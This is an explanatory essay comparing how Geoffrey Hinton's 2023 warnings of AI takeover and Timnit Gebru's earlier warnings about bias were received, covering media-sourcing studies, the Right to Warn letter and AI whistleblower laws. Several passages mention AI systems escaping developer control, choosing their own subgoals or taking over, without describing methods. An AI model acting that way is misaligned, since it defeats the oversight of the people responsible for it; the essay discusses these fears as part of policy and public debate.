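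Swoboda and colleagues divided the distraction argument into claims that extinction talk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. They found little support for any of these. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear of extinction. President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models.

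One of the paper's seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter calling for a pause, so at least one had a stake in the dispute. They also concede there may be some trade-offs. Their examples show that politicians could attend to both kinds of harm, and that those in California preferred to act on present harms, but not what politicians would have done if nobody had been talking about extinction. Companies could also exploit the warnings while resisting regulation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed the same statement on extinction as Hinton in May 2023, and Rolling Stone India, citing Time, reported that his company had lobbied to weaken the European Union's AI law.

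## Whose warnings about AI were believed, and why

Ethics researchers also criticised the way people received Hinton's warnings. In the week he resigned, Whittaker wrote on Twitter that she accepted that AI posed risks but was "ceaselessly annoyed by the pattern". She wrote that she, Gebru, Mitchell and other women had raised the alarm years before, and that their employers had retaliated and pushed them out, as Thalen reports. She told Fast Company that the earliest and most concrete concerns about AI had generally come from women, particularly Black women and other women of colour. She said people found those women easy to ignore, but their attitude to Hinton was "finally we're hearing it from the father, so it must be true". In Olson's column she added that the earlier critics had "much less power" than Hinton and had taken "real personal risks".

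Rolling Stone India made the argument at greatest length in its August 2023 feature about Gebru, Buolamwini, Noble, Chowdhury and Seeta Peña Gangadharan, a professor at the London School of Economics who studies how automated systems shut poor people out of services. As an example of what the women had warned about, the feature described a test in which researchers in California had GPT-2 complete sentences about what a man and a woman worked as. The man was a car salesman and the woman was a prostitute. According to the feature, the five women had called for regulation for years, but governments took an interest only once the harm threatened the wider population. By then, it said, the men who had built the technology were offering to fix it while standing to make a fortune from it. The feature included Hinton among these men, along with the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. The description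 fits the two chief executives better than Hinton, who had just left Google, though he had invested in at least one AI company.

The complaint combines several claims. It is fairly easy to check whether women warned earlier and whether they suffered for it. It is harder to establish that people believed Hinton more, because a front-page story is evidence of attention, and readers may pay attention to a warning they doubt. It is hardest to prove that they believed him because of his sex or race, since he differed from Gebru in many other ways.

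### Whether the two warnings were the same

A Twitter user quoted by Thalen wrote that Hinton's concerns were "the very same" ones over which Google had silenced Gebru and her team. This is partly true. The New York Times article about his resignation, which *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reproduces, mentioned a risk to jobs "soon" and a risk to humanity "somewhere down the line". Hinton also worried about fakes. Gebru and her co-authors had warned about the misuse of machine-written text more than two years earlier, so they deserve the credit on that subject.

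Nobody owes Gebru credit for the warning about AI takeover, however, because she considers it mistaken. She dismissed the idea in 2016. Swoboda and colleagues cite her remarks in June 2023 at RightsCon, a conference on technology and human rights, where she still questioned how far such worries deserved serious attention.

Hinton was not the first to warn of a takeover either. The mathematician Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that people should expect machines to take control at some stage, and Bostrom's book on superintelligence came out in 2014. Whittaker's history is well supported on bias. Two women, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, published "Bias in Computer Systems" in 1996, when hardly anyone else was writing about the subject. But the press gave Hinton more attention in 2023 than it had given most of the men who warned of a takeover before him, so his sex cannot fully explain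 the attention he received.

Rolling Stone India asked how the risk of extinction would have changed "if we'd listened to Gebru". The question has a reasonable answer, though it seems odd given her opinion of that risk. The Stochastic Parrots paper recommended that developers collect only as much text as they could document. Building GPT-4 under that rule would have been very difficult. If companies had followed it, they would have been slower to develop the systems Hinton fears, for reasons unrelated to AI takeover.

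### Gebru in 2020 and Hinton in 2023

| | Gebru, December 2020 | Hinton, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Position at Google | Co-lead of a team of about a dozen | Vice-president and engineering fellow |
| Standing | Doctorate three years earlier; co-author of "Gender Shades" | Turing Award; about 50 years of research |
| Main warning | Large language models absorb prejudice, harm the environment and mislead readers | AI may soon surpass people and take control |
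| Support for it | A review of published research | An argument about how networks learn, with no new experiment |
| Cost of giving it | Lost her job within days | Left when he chose, at 75 |
| Timing | Two years before ChatGPT | Five months after ChatGPT |
| Press | Wide coverage, mostly of her dispute with Google | Front page of the New York Times and many broadcast interviews, mostly about his fears |
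| Official response | Nine members of Congress wrote to Google | Governments were already discussing AI that week |

Being dismissed from Google was much harder on Gebru than resigning was on Hinton, who gave up a salary. She told Rolling Stone India that she spent the months after her dismissal dealing with the press, hiring lawyers and fending off stalkers, and that she lost weight from the stress.

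The press covered Gebru too. Cade Metz, who broke the news of Hinton's resignation, had also co-written the New York Times report on her dismissal. But the reports about her were mainly about how a company had treated an employee, and readers learned about her paper as the cause of the dispute. Hinton had no dispute with Google, so reporters could write about what he feared. This difference may be as important as any other reason why his warning became better known than hers.

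Hinton's effect on governments is easy to overstate. O'Brien reported on 3 May that the White House had called in the heads of Google, Microsoft and OpenAI to meet Vice-President Kamala Harris the next day, and that European lawmakers were speeding up work on new AI rules. But Hinton's resignation had become public only two days earlier, and the European Commission had proposed its AI law in 2021. The 2020 letter from Congress, by contrast, responded directly to what had happened to Gebru, though it did not oblige Google to do anything.

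Gebru also had the support of thousands of signatories in 2020, and her reputation kept growing afterwards. AI Magazine (2023) noted in April, before Hinton resigned, that Time had named her one of its 100 most influential people. That September, Time published its first list of influential people in AI. Women made up 39% of the list, according to *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025), a study that compared the listed people's views with the public's. MIT Media Lab announced that Buolamwini was on the list.

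President Biden invited Buolamwini to a private round table on AI in the summer of 2023. She told him about the growing use of face recognition in schools, health care and policing, and about Robert Williams, a Black man whom Detroit police had wrongly arrested in 2020 because of a false match. In August, with White House support, Chowdhury's organisation helped run an event at which thousands of members of the public tried to make chatbots misbehave. Mitchell later testified to a Senate subcommittee. Leach (2026) studied that subcommittee's six hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024 in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*. The 21 witnesses also included Bengio, but were overwhelmingly from the technology industry.

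By the middle of 2023, the American government was listening to women who had warned about AI's present harms. Most of these invitations came after ChatGPT's release, which fits the complaint that nobody in power had listened in time. But the invitations do not fit the stronger claim that people listened to Hinton instead of the women.

People did not clearly believe Hinton more than Gebru. Dean criticised the Stochastic Parrots paper but said that it "surveyed valid concerns", and a Language Log post described its contents as already well known. Few critics denied that language models pick up prejudice from their training text, but other AI researchers, such as Pedro Domingos, openly disbelieved Hinton's forecast. If belief means accepting that a warning is true, experts probably believed Gebru's warning more than Hinton's. Hinton got more attention, and nobody punished him. Companies kept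 building larger models after both warnings.

### Possible explanations

Miranda Fricker, a British philosopher, described one possible cause of such differences in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007). A listener commits testimonial injustice by believing a speaker less than the speaker deserves because of prejudice about the speaker's identity. One of her main examples is the white jury in Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, which convicts a Black man despite clear evidence of his innocence. Fricker also described a form in which prejudice stops people from asking for someone's opinion at all. If testimonial injustice explains the reception of AI warnings, people are likely to believe a woman's warning less than a man's even when both speakers have the same rank and evidence and give their warnings at the same time.

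Whittaker's remark about "the father" describes people believing a speaker too readily, which Fricker did not generally count as testimonial injustice. Whittaker's complaint better fits the philosopher José Medina's 2011 argument that listeners judge speakers against each other, so overrating one can mean underrating another.

The sociologist Robert Merton offered an explanation that does not require prejudice. In a 1968 paper, he argued that famous scientists receive more credit than unknown ones for similar work, which he called the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have. His evidence included interviews with Nobel laureates, some of whom knew they were getting credit for their junior colleagues' work. Merton thought this was unfair to the junior scientists but had some use, because nobody can read everything and a famous name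 draws attention to important work. If he was right, people would have listened to a Turing Award winner over a researcher without the award, regardless of either person's gender.

Margaret Rossiter, a historian of science, argued in 1993 that women also lose credit because they are women. She called this the Matilda effect, after Matilda Joslyn Gage, a 19th-century women's rights campaigner who had written about it. One of Rossiter's cases was the physicist Lise Meitner, who helped to discover nuclear fission with Otto Hahn, but Hahn alone received a Nobel Prize for it. Merton's paper on the Matthew effect is arguably another case. Harriet Zuckerman conducted the interviews with laureates, and Merton later admitted that she should have been his co-author.

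If the public accepted Gebru's warning about machine-written text but came to think of it as Hinton's, she would have suffered the Matilda effect, which is about credit, but not testimonial injustice, which is about belief. The Twitter user who said their concerns were the same was making roughly that complaint.

Hinton was also warning against his own life's work. People tend to trust a statement that goes against the speaker's interests, and courts sometimes admit such statements when they would exclude other hearsay. The New York Times emphasised this reversal at the top of its article, saying that Hinton had "nurtured the technology" for half a century and now feared it would do serious harm. Gebru's warning went against her interests too, because it criticised a technology her employer was selling. But she was already known for finding faults in AI, so further criticism from her surprised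 nobody. If this explanation is right, any pioneer who changed sides, man or woman, would attract attention.

Interest in AI after ChatGPT, rather than anything about Hinton or Gebru, could explain much of the difference in how their warnings were received. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) reviews research showing that journalists had been writing far more about AI since about 2014 to 2016, so Gebru already had an audience in 2020. But few readers had knowingly used a large language model by then. If ChatGPT explains the difference, warnings of every kind, including Gebru's, should have received more attention after November 2022.

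Rolling Stone India's explanation was that governments acted once the harm could reach people outside marginalised groups. On this view, a warning of danger to everybody will be taken more seriously than a warning of danger to Black women, whoever gives it. That would still be unjust, but the prejudice would be against the people at risk and not necessarily against the person speaking for them.

### Comparison cases

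In 2015, when Hinton was already a celebrated scientist at Google, he gave a New Yorker reporter much the same argument about controlling a more intelligent machine that he made on CNN in 2023. The public took little notice. His sex and race were the same both times, so they cannot explain why he received so much more attention in 2023. By then he had won the Turing Award, brought his forecast forward by decades and left his job, and ChatGPT had been released.

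Bengio had won the same award as Hinton and had been warning about biased data for years. He was the only one of the three winners who had not taken a job with a technology giant. Yet Buolamwini and Gebru became the public faces of the problem, because they had measured it. His case suggests that an eminent man does not automatically take over a warning from the women who gave it, at least when they have done the best-known research. It also suggests that eminence was not enough to make bias front-page news.

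Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, has long dismissed fears of an AI takeover. Because the three disagreed, scientific fame alone may not explain whose warnings people believed. Anyone who trusted Turing Award winners would still have had to choose between LeCun and the other two.

Women who warned of an AI takeover would make a better test of prejudice, because they gave the same warning as Hinton. In July 2022 Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, published a long argument that the easiest way to build very powerful AI would probably lead to a takeover. It was widely read by people who worked on the subject, but not by the general public. Most men who wrote about takeover before ChatGPT also failed to reach the public, and Cotra was neither a famous scientist nor an inventor of the technology. Her case fits the Matthew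 effect and the ChatGPT explanation at least as well as it fits prejudice.

Luba Kassova, an expert on gender equity in news, gave two more recent examples in her Guardian article *Where Are All The 'Godmothers' Of AI?* (2023). Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, members of OpenAI's board, voted in November 2023 to dismiss the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. He soon returned, and both women lost their seats. Kassova feared that the concerns of women like them would go to waste. Two men, Adam D'Angelo and Hinton's former student Ilya Sutskever, had also voted to dismiss Altman. Sutskever lost his seat, while D'Angelo kept his. Four people are too few to show a pattern. The board also gave Altman's lack of candour as its reason, so the episode is a poor test of how people respond to a warning about AI.

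Nobody can settle whether people believed Hinton because of his fame or his gender by comparing him with an equally famous woman who turned against deep learning in the same month. By 2023, only three women had won the Turing Award since it began in 1966. This scarcity also weakens the argument that people believed Hinton because of his fame rather than prejudice. If women found it harder to get the jobs and prizes that make a scientist famous, listeners who trusted only famous scientists would repeat that disadvantage even if they were not prejudiced themselves.

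### Whom journalists quote about AI

Counts of how often experts appear in the news allow a rough test of some of these explanations. The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* searched 114 major news outlets for mentions, up to September 2019, of the 150 most-cited AI academics in Britain and the 150 most-cited in the United States. It then used a statistical model to estimate which of the academics' characteristics were associated with more mentions.

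Links to industry mattered most. The 16% of academics who had such links received 64.8% of the mentions but only 18.3% of the academic citations. In the model, a link to industry was associated with about 21 times as many mentions in the United States and 35 times as many in Britain, with a large margin of error. Citation counts made no detectable difference. The ten most-mentioned academics in each country received at least 70% of all mentions, while more than half of the 300 received none.

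This is a kind of Matthew effect, but it depends more on fame in the press than on standing among scientists. The journalists the researchers interviewed said they had little time and went back to people who had given them good quotations before. Some also took quotations from other outlets' articles. Companies have large press offices and like to hire well-known academics, so an industry job may be a result of fame as well as a cause of it. Hinton, who divided his time between Google and a university, was the kind of expert journalists tend to call, although the study did not cover Canada.

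Only 18 of the 300 academics were women. They received 6.7% of the mentions, slightly more than their 6% share of the group. In the United States, being a woman was associated with about four times as many mentions, whereas testimonial injustice would lead to fewer. But that estimate is based on eight women, and one or two famous ones could account for it. The ten British women received 1.4% of the British mentions. The study also began with people who were already among the most cited, so it could not detect prejudice that had kept other women out of that group.

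More recent counts cover everyone who speaks in the news about AI, including executives and politicians. Eizmendi-Iraola and Peña-Fernández (2026), in *¿Quién puede hablar sobre inteligencia artificial?*, identified 529 people used as sources in 311 online articles with AI in the headline, published by the Spanish newspapers El País and El Mundo in the first half of 2025. Kassova's company had earlier compared how often "he" and "she" were quoted in English-language news about AI in 2023, and found that men were quoted 3.7 times as often as women. For comparison, ANU Fenner School's *New research shows men still outnumber women as experts in science news* (2026) reports a count of Australian science coverage, and Mohla (2024), in *Thinking beyond Bias*, cites an older estimate of women's share of authors at leading AI conferences.

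| Group | Women's share |
|---|---|
| People quoted in English-language AI news, 2023 (Kassova) | About 21% |
| Sources in Spanish AI news, 2025 (Eizmendi-Iraola and Peña-Fernández) | 27% |
| People in Spanish news on all subjects, 2025 (Eizmendi-Iraola and Peña-Fernández) | About 29% |
| People quoted in Australian science news, 2018 to 2022 (ANU Fenner School) | 45% |
| Authors at leading AI conferences (Mohla) | 18% |

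Women's share of voices in AI news is close to their share of the news in general, and somewhat above their share of authors at AI conferences. Journalists could have produced figures like these by calling the experts available to them, without any prejudice against women who warn about AI. The Australian figure shows that science coverage can come much closer to equality, though Australian science includes fields with far more women than AI has. The problem also extends beyond technology reporting. The Persistent's *When An Expert Is Needed, Media Still Quotes Mostly Men* describes a survey of news in 160 countries on one day in May 2025, which found that women appeared more often as eyewitnesses or members of the public than as experts.

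In the Spanish study, women were 19% of the sources in articles about the technology itself, but 37% in articles about health and 40% in articles about education. In articles that presented AI as a threat, their share was 30%, slightly above average. Eizmendi-Iraola and Peña-Fernández conclude that the press associates men with technical knowledge and women with social effects. That association could have helped Hinton, because a forecast that machines will surpass people sounds like a technical judgment, even though much of it concerns politics and human behaviour. But the study did not measure whether readers believed the women less. Neither it nor the Reuters Institute's study recorded anyone's race, so they cannot be used to test Whittaker's claim about women of colour.

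Journalists writing about AI still seem to quote people from technology companies most. Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, found that 67% of the people quoted in a sample of New York Times articles on AI from early 2024 worked in the commercial technology industry, but gives no sample size. The newspaper tended to call industry people "experts" and to present people from universities and charities as sceptics or "outside" experts. *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*, a study of 12,000 articles from 2025 by the media-analysis company CARMA, found that chief executives made up 43% of the leading commentators. Among the heads of AI companies, Altman had a third of the coverage. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had 4%, although he often warns about the dangers of AI, so warning about catastrophe evidently does not guarantee attention.

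The press has paid more attention to the subjects ethics researchers study than to the researchers themselves. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), which compared news coverage across countries, found that journalists tended to emphasise socioeconomic and environmental risks. The Stochastic Parrots paper had discussed several risks of this kind. Newspapers can report these harms often and still mostly quote executives about them.

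### Which concerns researchers took up

AI research has shifted towards the kind of danger that worries Hinton. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. Papers on AI safety rose from 0.5% of the total to 6.4% and overtook papers on AI ethics. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities.

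Silva quotes the ranking of harms that Hinton gave Rolling Stone, and argues that the field of AI safety decides whose suffering counts as a catastrophe. The growth in safety research is striking, but some of the other results follow from how Silva defined the categories. Silva assigned each paper to only one category and counted research on discrimination as ethics, so unsurprisingly no safety paper had race as its main subject. "Safety" also included work on understanding and securing present systems, much of which has little to do with AI takeover. Silva's figures cannot show that researchers changed direction because they trusted Hinton more than Gebru. AI companies were building more capable models throughout those years, which gave researchers other reasons to study how to control them.

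### The New York Times list of December 2023

On 3 December 2023, the New York Times published a guide to the people behind "the modern artificial intelligence movement". All 12 people it named were men. VentureBeat lists them as Altman, Amodei, Bill Gates, Demis Hassabis, Hinton, Reid Hoffman, Elon Musk, Satya Nadella, Larry Page, Peter Thiel, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Mark Zuckerberg. The founder of a podcast about women in technology started a petition, *We Demand The New York Times to Update the AI Influencers List*. Brookings, an American think tank, later called the omission of women glaring.

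Critics were right about the facts, but the list is weak evidence about whose warnings people believed. The newspaper said it was naming people who had worked for more than a decade to "fuel" AI, and eight of the 12 were best known for running or financing companies. By that standard, it could defend leaving out Gebru and Mitchell, who had become known for criticising the technology. It also left out Bengio and LeCun. Yudkowsky, who was included, is also a critic and probably the person best known for predicting an AI takeover, but he had helped the industry by introducing the founders of DeepMind to Thiel, who became an early investor.

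The list is better evidence of the Matilda effect because it left out Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor and former chief scientist at Google's cloud business. Li created ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs. Hinton and his students used it to train the network that won the 2012 image-recognition contest and made him famous outside his field.

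## Hinton, his critics and company insiders since 2024

In May 2023, Jake Tapper asked Hinton whether he wished he had stood behind earlier whistleblowers, and Hinton did not say. On 4 June 2024, a new group of whistleblowers, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Google's main AI laboratory), published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Hinton endorsed it, along with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has long warned about AI takeover.

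### The Right to Warn letter

The letter grew out of a dispute over an exit agreement. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise never to disparage the company, risking nearly $2 million of shares he had already earned. He explained this on LessWrong, and the group formed from the conversations that followed, according to AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*.

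The signers wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be ignoring those concerns. Ordinary whistleblower law did not help much, because it protects people who report illegal activity, and many of the risks the signers feared involved no illegal activity.

They asked AI companies for four commitments. The companies would give up agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and would not punish critics by withholding shares or other benefits they had earned. They would set up an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation. They would let staff criticise their technology in public, as long as staff protected trade secrets. They would not retaliate against anyone who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

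Eleven of the 13 signers were current or former OpenAI employees. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only person to sign by name while working for one of the companies, and AIWI reports that he still works there.

The third commitment would have helped Gebru most. Her paper reviewed published research, and Google did not complain that it revealed secrets. A company that kept this commitment could not have ordered her to withdraw the paper because product leaders found it unacceptable. The commitments would have done less for Mitchell, who had been looking for evidence of discrimination at work, because the signers asked for protection only for concerns about risks from AI.

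An employer's promise of protection cannot replace the support from colleagues that Whittaker had called for in Fast Company. A company that wants to get rid of a critic can usually find another reason, and someone then has to dispute that reason in public.

Hinton gave these employees roughly the support his critics had wanted him to give Gebru when he endorsed the letter. He risked little, since he had left Google a year earlier and most of the signers had worked for a rival. But some of the signers had jobs to lose, and his endorsement made it harder to dismiss the group as a few disgruntled staff.

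*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the insiders' letter that Hinton endorsed, covers more than AI takeover, although most of the press coverage treated it as a warning about that. Its list of risks begins with "the further entrenchment of existing inequalities", goes on to manipulation and misinformation, and ends with loss of control and possible extinction. Its references include a statement about biased algorithms that deny people life-saving healthcare, from researchers at FAccT, the conference that had published the Stochastic Parrots paper. They also include the statement on extinction that Hinton signed in 2023. The letter does not rank the two kinds of danger.

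The signers acknowledged that they were "not the first to encounter or speak about these issues", but they did not name anyone who had spoken earlier. Others connected their case to earlier ones. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) describes a cycle in which a company sets up a safety or ethics team, loses interest when the work gets in the way of business, and disbands the team in a reorganisation after its members speak out. Gebru's firing is one of its examples. AIWI's case study *Timnit Gebru* also puts both cases under the heading "Suppression of Knowledge on AI Risks".

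### Hinton's pride in Sutskever

In October 2024 Hinton and the physicist John Hopfield won the Nobel Prize in Physics. At a press conference soon after the announcement, Hinton thanked his mentors and students and added, "I'm particularly proud of the fact that one of my students fired Sam Altman." He meant Ilya Sutskever, who helped lead the board members who briefly removed Altman from OpenAI in November 2023. Asked to explain, Hinton said OpenAI had set out to develop AI safely, but Altman had turned out to care much less about safety than about profits (ABC News, *AI is having its Nobel moment*).

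Hinton's pride in Altman's removal is hard to reconcile with the reason he gave in August 2023 for never commenting on Gebru's firing. He said then that colleagues he trusted disagreed about it. People at OpenAI also disagreed bitterly about Altman's removal. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave unless the board took him back, and within days Hinton's student Sutskever publicly said he deeply regretted his own part in it.

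Some differences between the two cases favour Hinton. He had taught Sutskever and trusted his judgment, whereas he said he had never dealt with Gebru. He also commented on the OpenAI dismissal 11 months afterwards, when more was known about the company, including its exit agreements. But when Rolling Stone asked him about Gebru's case, he had had well over two years to think about it. The most likely explanation is that he was willing to take sides in a disputed dismissal when it concerned the danger that worried him most and the company had never employed him.

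Leaving Google made Hinton more willing to criticise it. In April 2025 he told CBS News that he was disappointed with the company for reversing its position on military uses of AI. In 2018 he had raised the same objection privately with Sergey Brin but kept it from the colleagues who were protesting. He had told Tapper that concerns are easier to voice after leaving a company, and this seems to have been true of him, at least on that subject.

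### What he has said about present harms

Hinton said the Nobel Prize would "make people take me more seriously" when he warned about AI, according to University of Toronto Mississauga's *As his public stature grows*. The prize was for work on neural networks from the 1980s and added no evidence about AI takeover, so he was counting on the Matthew effect, by which eminent scientists get extra credit. His critics had complained about this advantage, and they could reasonably ask what he would use it for.

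Hinton had a few minutes to address a very large audience at the Nobel banquet on 10 December 2024, and he chose to include AI's "many short-term risks". BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton decries tech companies chasing "short-term profits" in Nobel Prize acceptance speech* gives his list. He said AI had already created echo chambers by showing people content that makes them indignant. Authoritarian governments were using it for mass surveillance, and criminals were using it for phishing, the theft of passwords and money through deceptive messages. In the near future, people might use it to create new viruses and to build weapons that decide for themselves whom to kill. He said all of these risks needed "urgent and forceful attention" from governments and international organisations.

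Hinton then turned to "a longer term existential threat" that would arise when people create digital beings more intelligent than themselves. "We have no idea whether we can stay in control," he said, according to *Geoffrey Hinton Nobel Prize laureate banquet speech*.

Hinton did not include discrimination among the urgent problems he named in Stockholm, though he had told Rolling Stone sixteen months earlier that bias and discrimination needed urgent attention. He did mention surveillance, which ethics researchers study, but only by authoritarian governments. That left out cases like that of Porcha Woodruff, whom police in Detroit arrested after a false face match. The dangers he chose could affect almost anybody. Mitchell had objected in 2023 that he was skipping over harms that fall mainly on women and minorities, and the speech would have given her no reason to change her mind.

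In the speech, Hinton arranged the dangers by date, from those already here to those that might come later, and asked for urgent action on the early ones. He did not rank bias below takeover there either. His clearest comparison of the two is still from August 2023, when he told Rolling Stone that takeover was the more serious threat to humanity. He continues to spend more of his time on takeover. At a Toronto lecture in the summer of 2025, his two main claims were that large language models understand language and that AI could pose an existential risk, as Kalvapalle (2025) reports in *Geoffrey Hinton discusses promise and perils of AI at Toronto Tech Week*.

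Hinton has changed his mind more about companies. In May 2023 he said that Google had acted very responsibly, and that technology firms were the most likely to see how to keep AI under control. In Stockholm he warned that companies chasing short-term profits would not prioritize safety. Whittaker had argued in 2023 that the real danger lay in a handful of corporations deciding what AI does and whom it serves. By the end of 2024 she and Hinton still disagreed about which harms would follow, but they gave much the same reason for not leaving AI to the industry.

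### The critics' later work

Bender set out the case at length in *The AI Con* (2025), written with Hanna, who had left Google for Gebru's institute. They treat predictions of doom and promises of a golden age as two versions of the same hype, since both depend on exaggerating what AI systems can do now or will soon be able to do. The criticism applies to Hinton's warnings as well as to the companies' advertising. It is weaker against him than it would have been in 2023, because AI systems have improved very quickly since then, though rapid improvement does not prove that they will seek power.

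In a 2024 article, "The TESCREAL Bundle", Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres traced the ambition to build a machine with general intelligence to a group of movements with roots in eugenics. They recommended building systems for defined purposes, which engineers can test, instead of systems meant to do everything. Even if this history is entirely right, it doesn't make an AI takeover less likely. The recommendation is more relevant to Hinton's fear, because a system that can only translate or read scans has little opportunity to take control.

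Mitchell has come closest to Hinton's subject. In "Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed" (2025), she and three colleagues at Hugging Face argued that the risks to people grow as users give a system more control. An agent is a program that carries out a task in many steps with little supervision, as AutoGPT did crudely in 2023. Hinton had expected machines that choose their own subgoals to cause trouble, and Mitchell and her colleagues want people to keep that choice. Their argument does not depend on machines being more intelligent than their users, so someone can accept it while rejecting Hinton's forecast.

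### What the law now protects

Gebru and Hinton want much the same legal protection for whistleblowers, and Gebru's allies had asked for it long before the Right to Warn letter. Two weeks after Google fired Mitchell, a group of its employees called the firings a matter of "urgent public concern" and pressed for stronger laws to protect AI researchers who blow the whistle, according to VentureBeat's *Google employee group urges Congress to strengthen whistleblower protections for AI researchers*. Gebru later put whistleblower protection first on a list of reforms published by MIT Sloan, followed by anti-discrimination laws.

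California passed the first of the new laws, SB 53, in September 2025. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Since January 2026 they may not retaliate against certain employees who report a "catastrophic risk". Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* gives the definition. The risk has to be that a single incident will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage to property. The incident must also be of a particular kind:

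- The model gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision.
- It escapes the control of its developer or user.

The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists, and may report it to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. If the employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report probably contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it (FindLaw has the full text).

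These terms have large gaps. Only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" can report a catastrophic risk under SB 53. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing the group, and a California State Assembly analysis confirms that legislators removed contractors from the bill. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify, and that the law does not expressly protect anyone who goes public, even when danger is imminent. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, although the employee's lawsuit could cost the company much more.

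Illinois adopted a similar law on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Its whistleblower terms take effect in January 2027 and use almost the same definition of catastrophic risk. SB 53 already requires the anonymous channel and monthly updates that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents as an advance on California. The Illinois law is weaker in one respect, since it rules out private lawsuits, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes. New York's AI law has no whistleblower terms, though the state's general employment law already protects people who report a danger to public health or safety.

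The federal proposal, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, is broader. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with five senators from both parties. It covers contractors and former staff, and would protect them if they told a regulator, Congress or a manager about a breach of federal law involving AI or a failure to deal with "a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. An employer that retaliated would have to give the person the job back and pay double the lost wages, and no contract could take these rights away.

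The bill was still not law in August 2026. In June, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons had offered nearly the same terms as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of a vote. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate's armed services committee had each passed a version of the defence bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

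### Gebru's case under these rules

| Protection | What an employee may report | To whom | Would it cover Gebru's paper? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's general whistleblower law | A suspected breach of the law | Government agencies and managers | No |
| California's SB 53 | A catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | State attorney general, federal authorities and managers | No |
| Federal bill | A breach of federal law involving AI, or neglect of a substantial and specific danger | Regulators, Congress and managers | Probably not |
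| Right to Warn commitments (voluntary) | Concerns about risks from AI | The public, the board, regulators and an independent organisation | Yes |

SB 53 would not have protected Gebru in 2020, because no company had then trained a model anywhere near the law's computing threshold. GPT-3 used about one three-hundredth of the threshold amount. As late as January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI knew of only two developers that met the threshold, OpenAI and xAI, so it was unclear whether the law applied to Google. Even if the law had applied, a court might not have counted Gebru's job, studying ethical problems, as managing the risk of critical safety incidents.

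The paper's subject would have been a bigger obstacle, because prejudiced text, carbon emissions and a man's arrest over a mistranslated greeting are not among the three kinds of catastrophe. An employee's warning that a model will escape human control can be protected if the possible damage is large enough, but a report that it treats Black women worse can be protected only if the treatment breaks the law. SB 53 therefore gives priority to much the same harms as Hinton does, though California's legislators may never have considered his ranking.

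The federal bill could protect more warnings about bias. American law already forbids discrimination in hiring and housing, so an employee who told a regulator that a recruiting tool was rejecting women could claim to be reporting a breach of federal law. Amazon's abandoned tool might have been such a case. The Stochastic Parrots paper made a more general argument about how companies build language models and did not accuse Google of breaking the law. Gebru could have argued that biased models endanger public health or safety, but she would have had trouble showing that the danger was "specific".

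Gebru also submitted the paper to an academic conference, and neither SB 53 nor the federal bill protects publication. Both are written for whistleblowers who have a secret to report to someone in authority. Gebru's dispute was about whether Google could stop its own scientists from publishing an argument based on research anyone could read.

Gebru's strongest legal argument probably concerned the email rather than the paper. She had complained of discrimination in the email, and laws already in force in 2020 forbid employers from punishing staff for such complaints. Mitchell could have made the same argument at least as strongly. Google would have answered that Gebru resigned and that Mitchell broke its data rules, and a court would have had to decide whether those were the real reasons.

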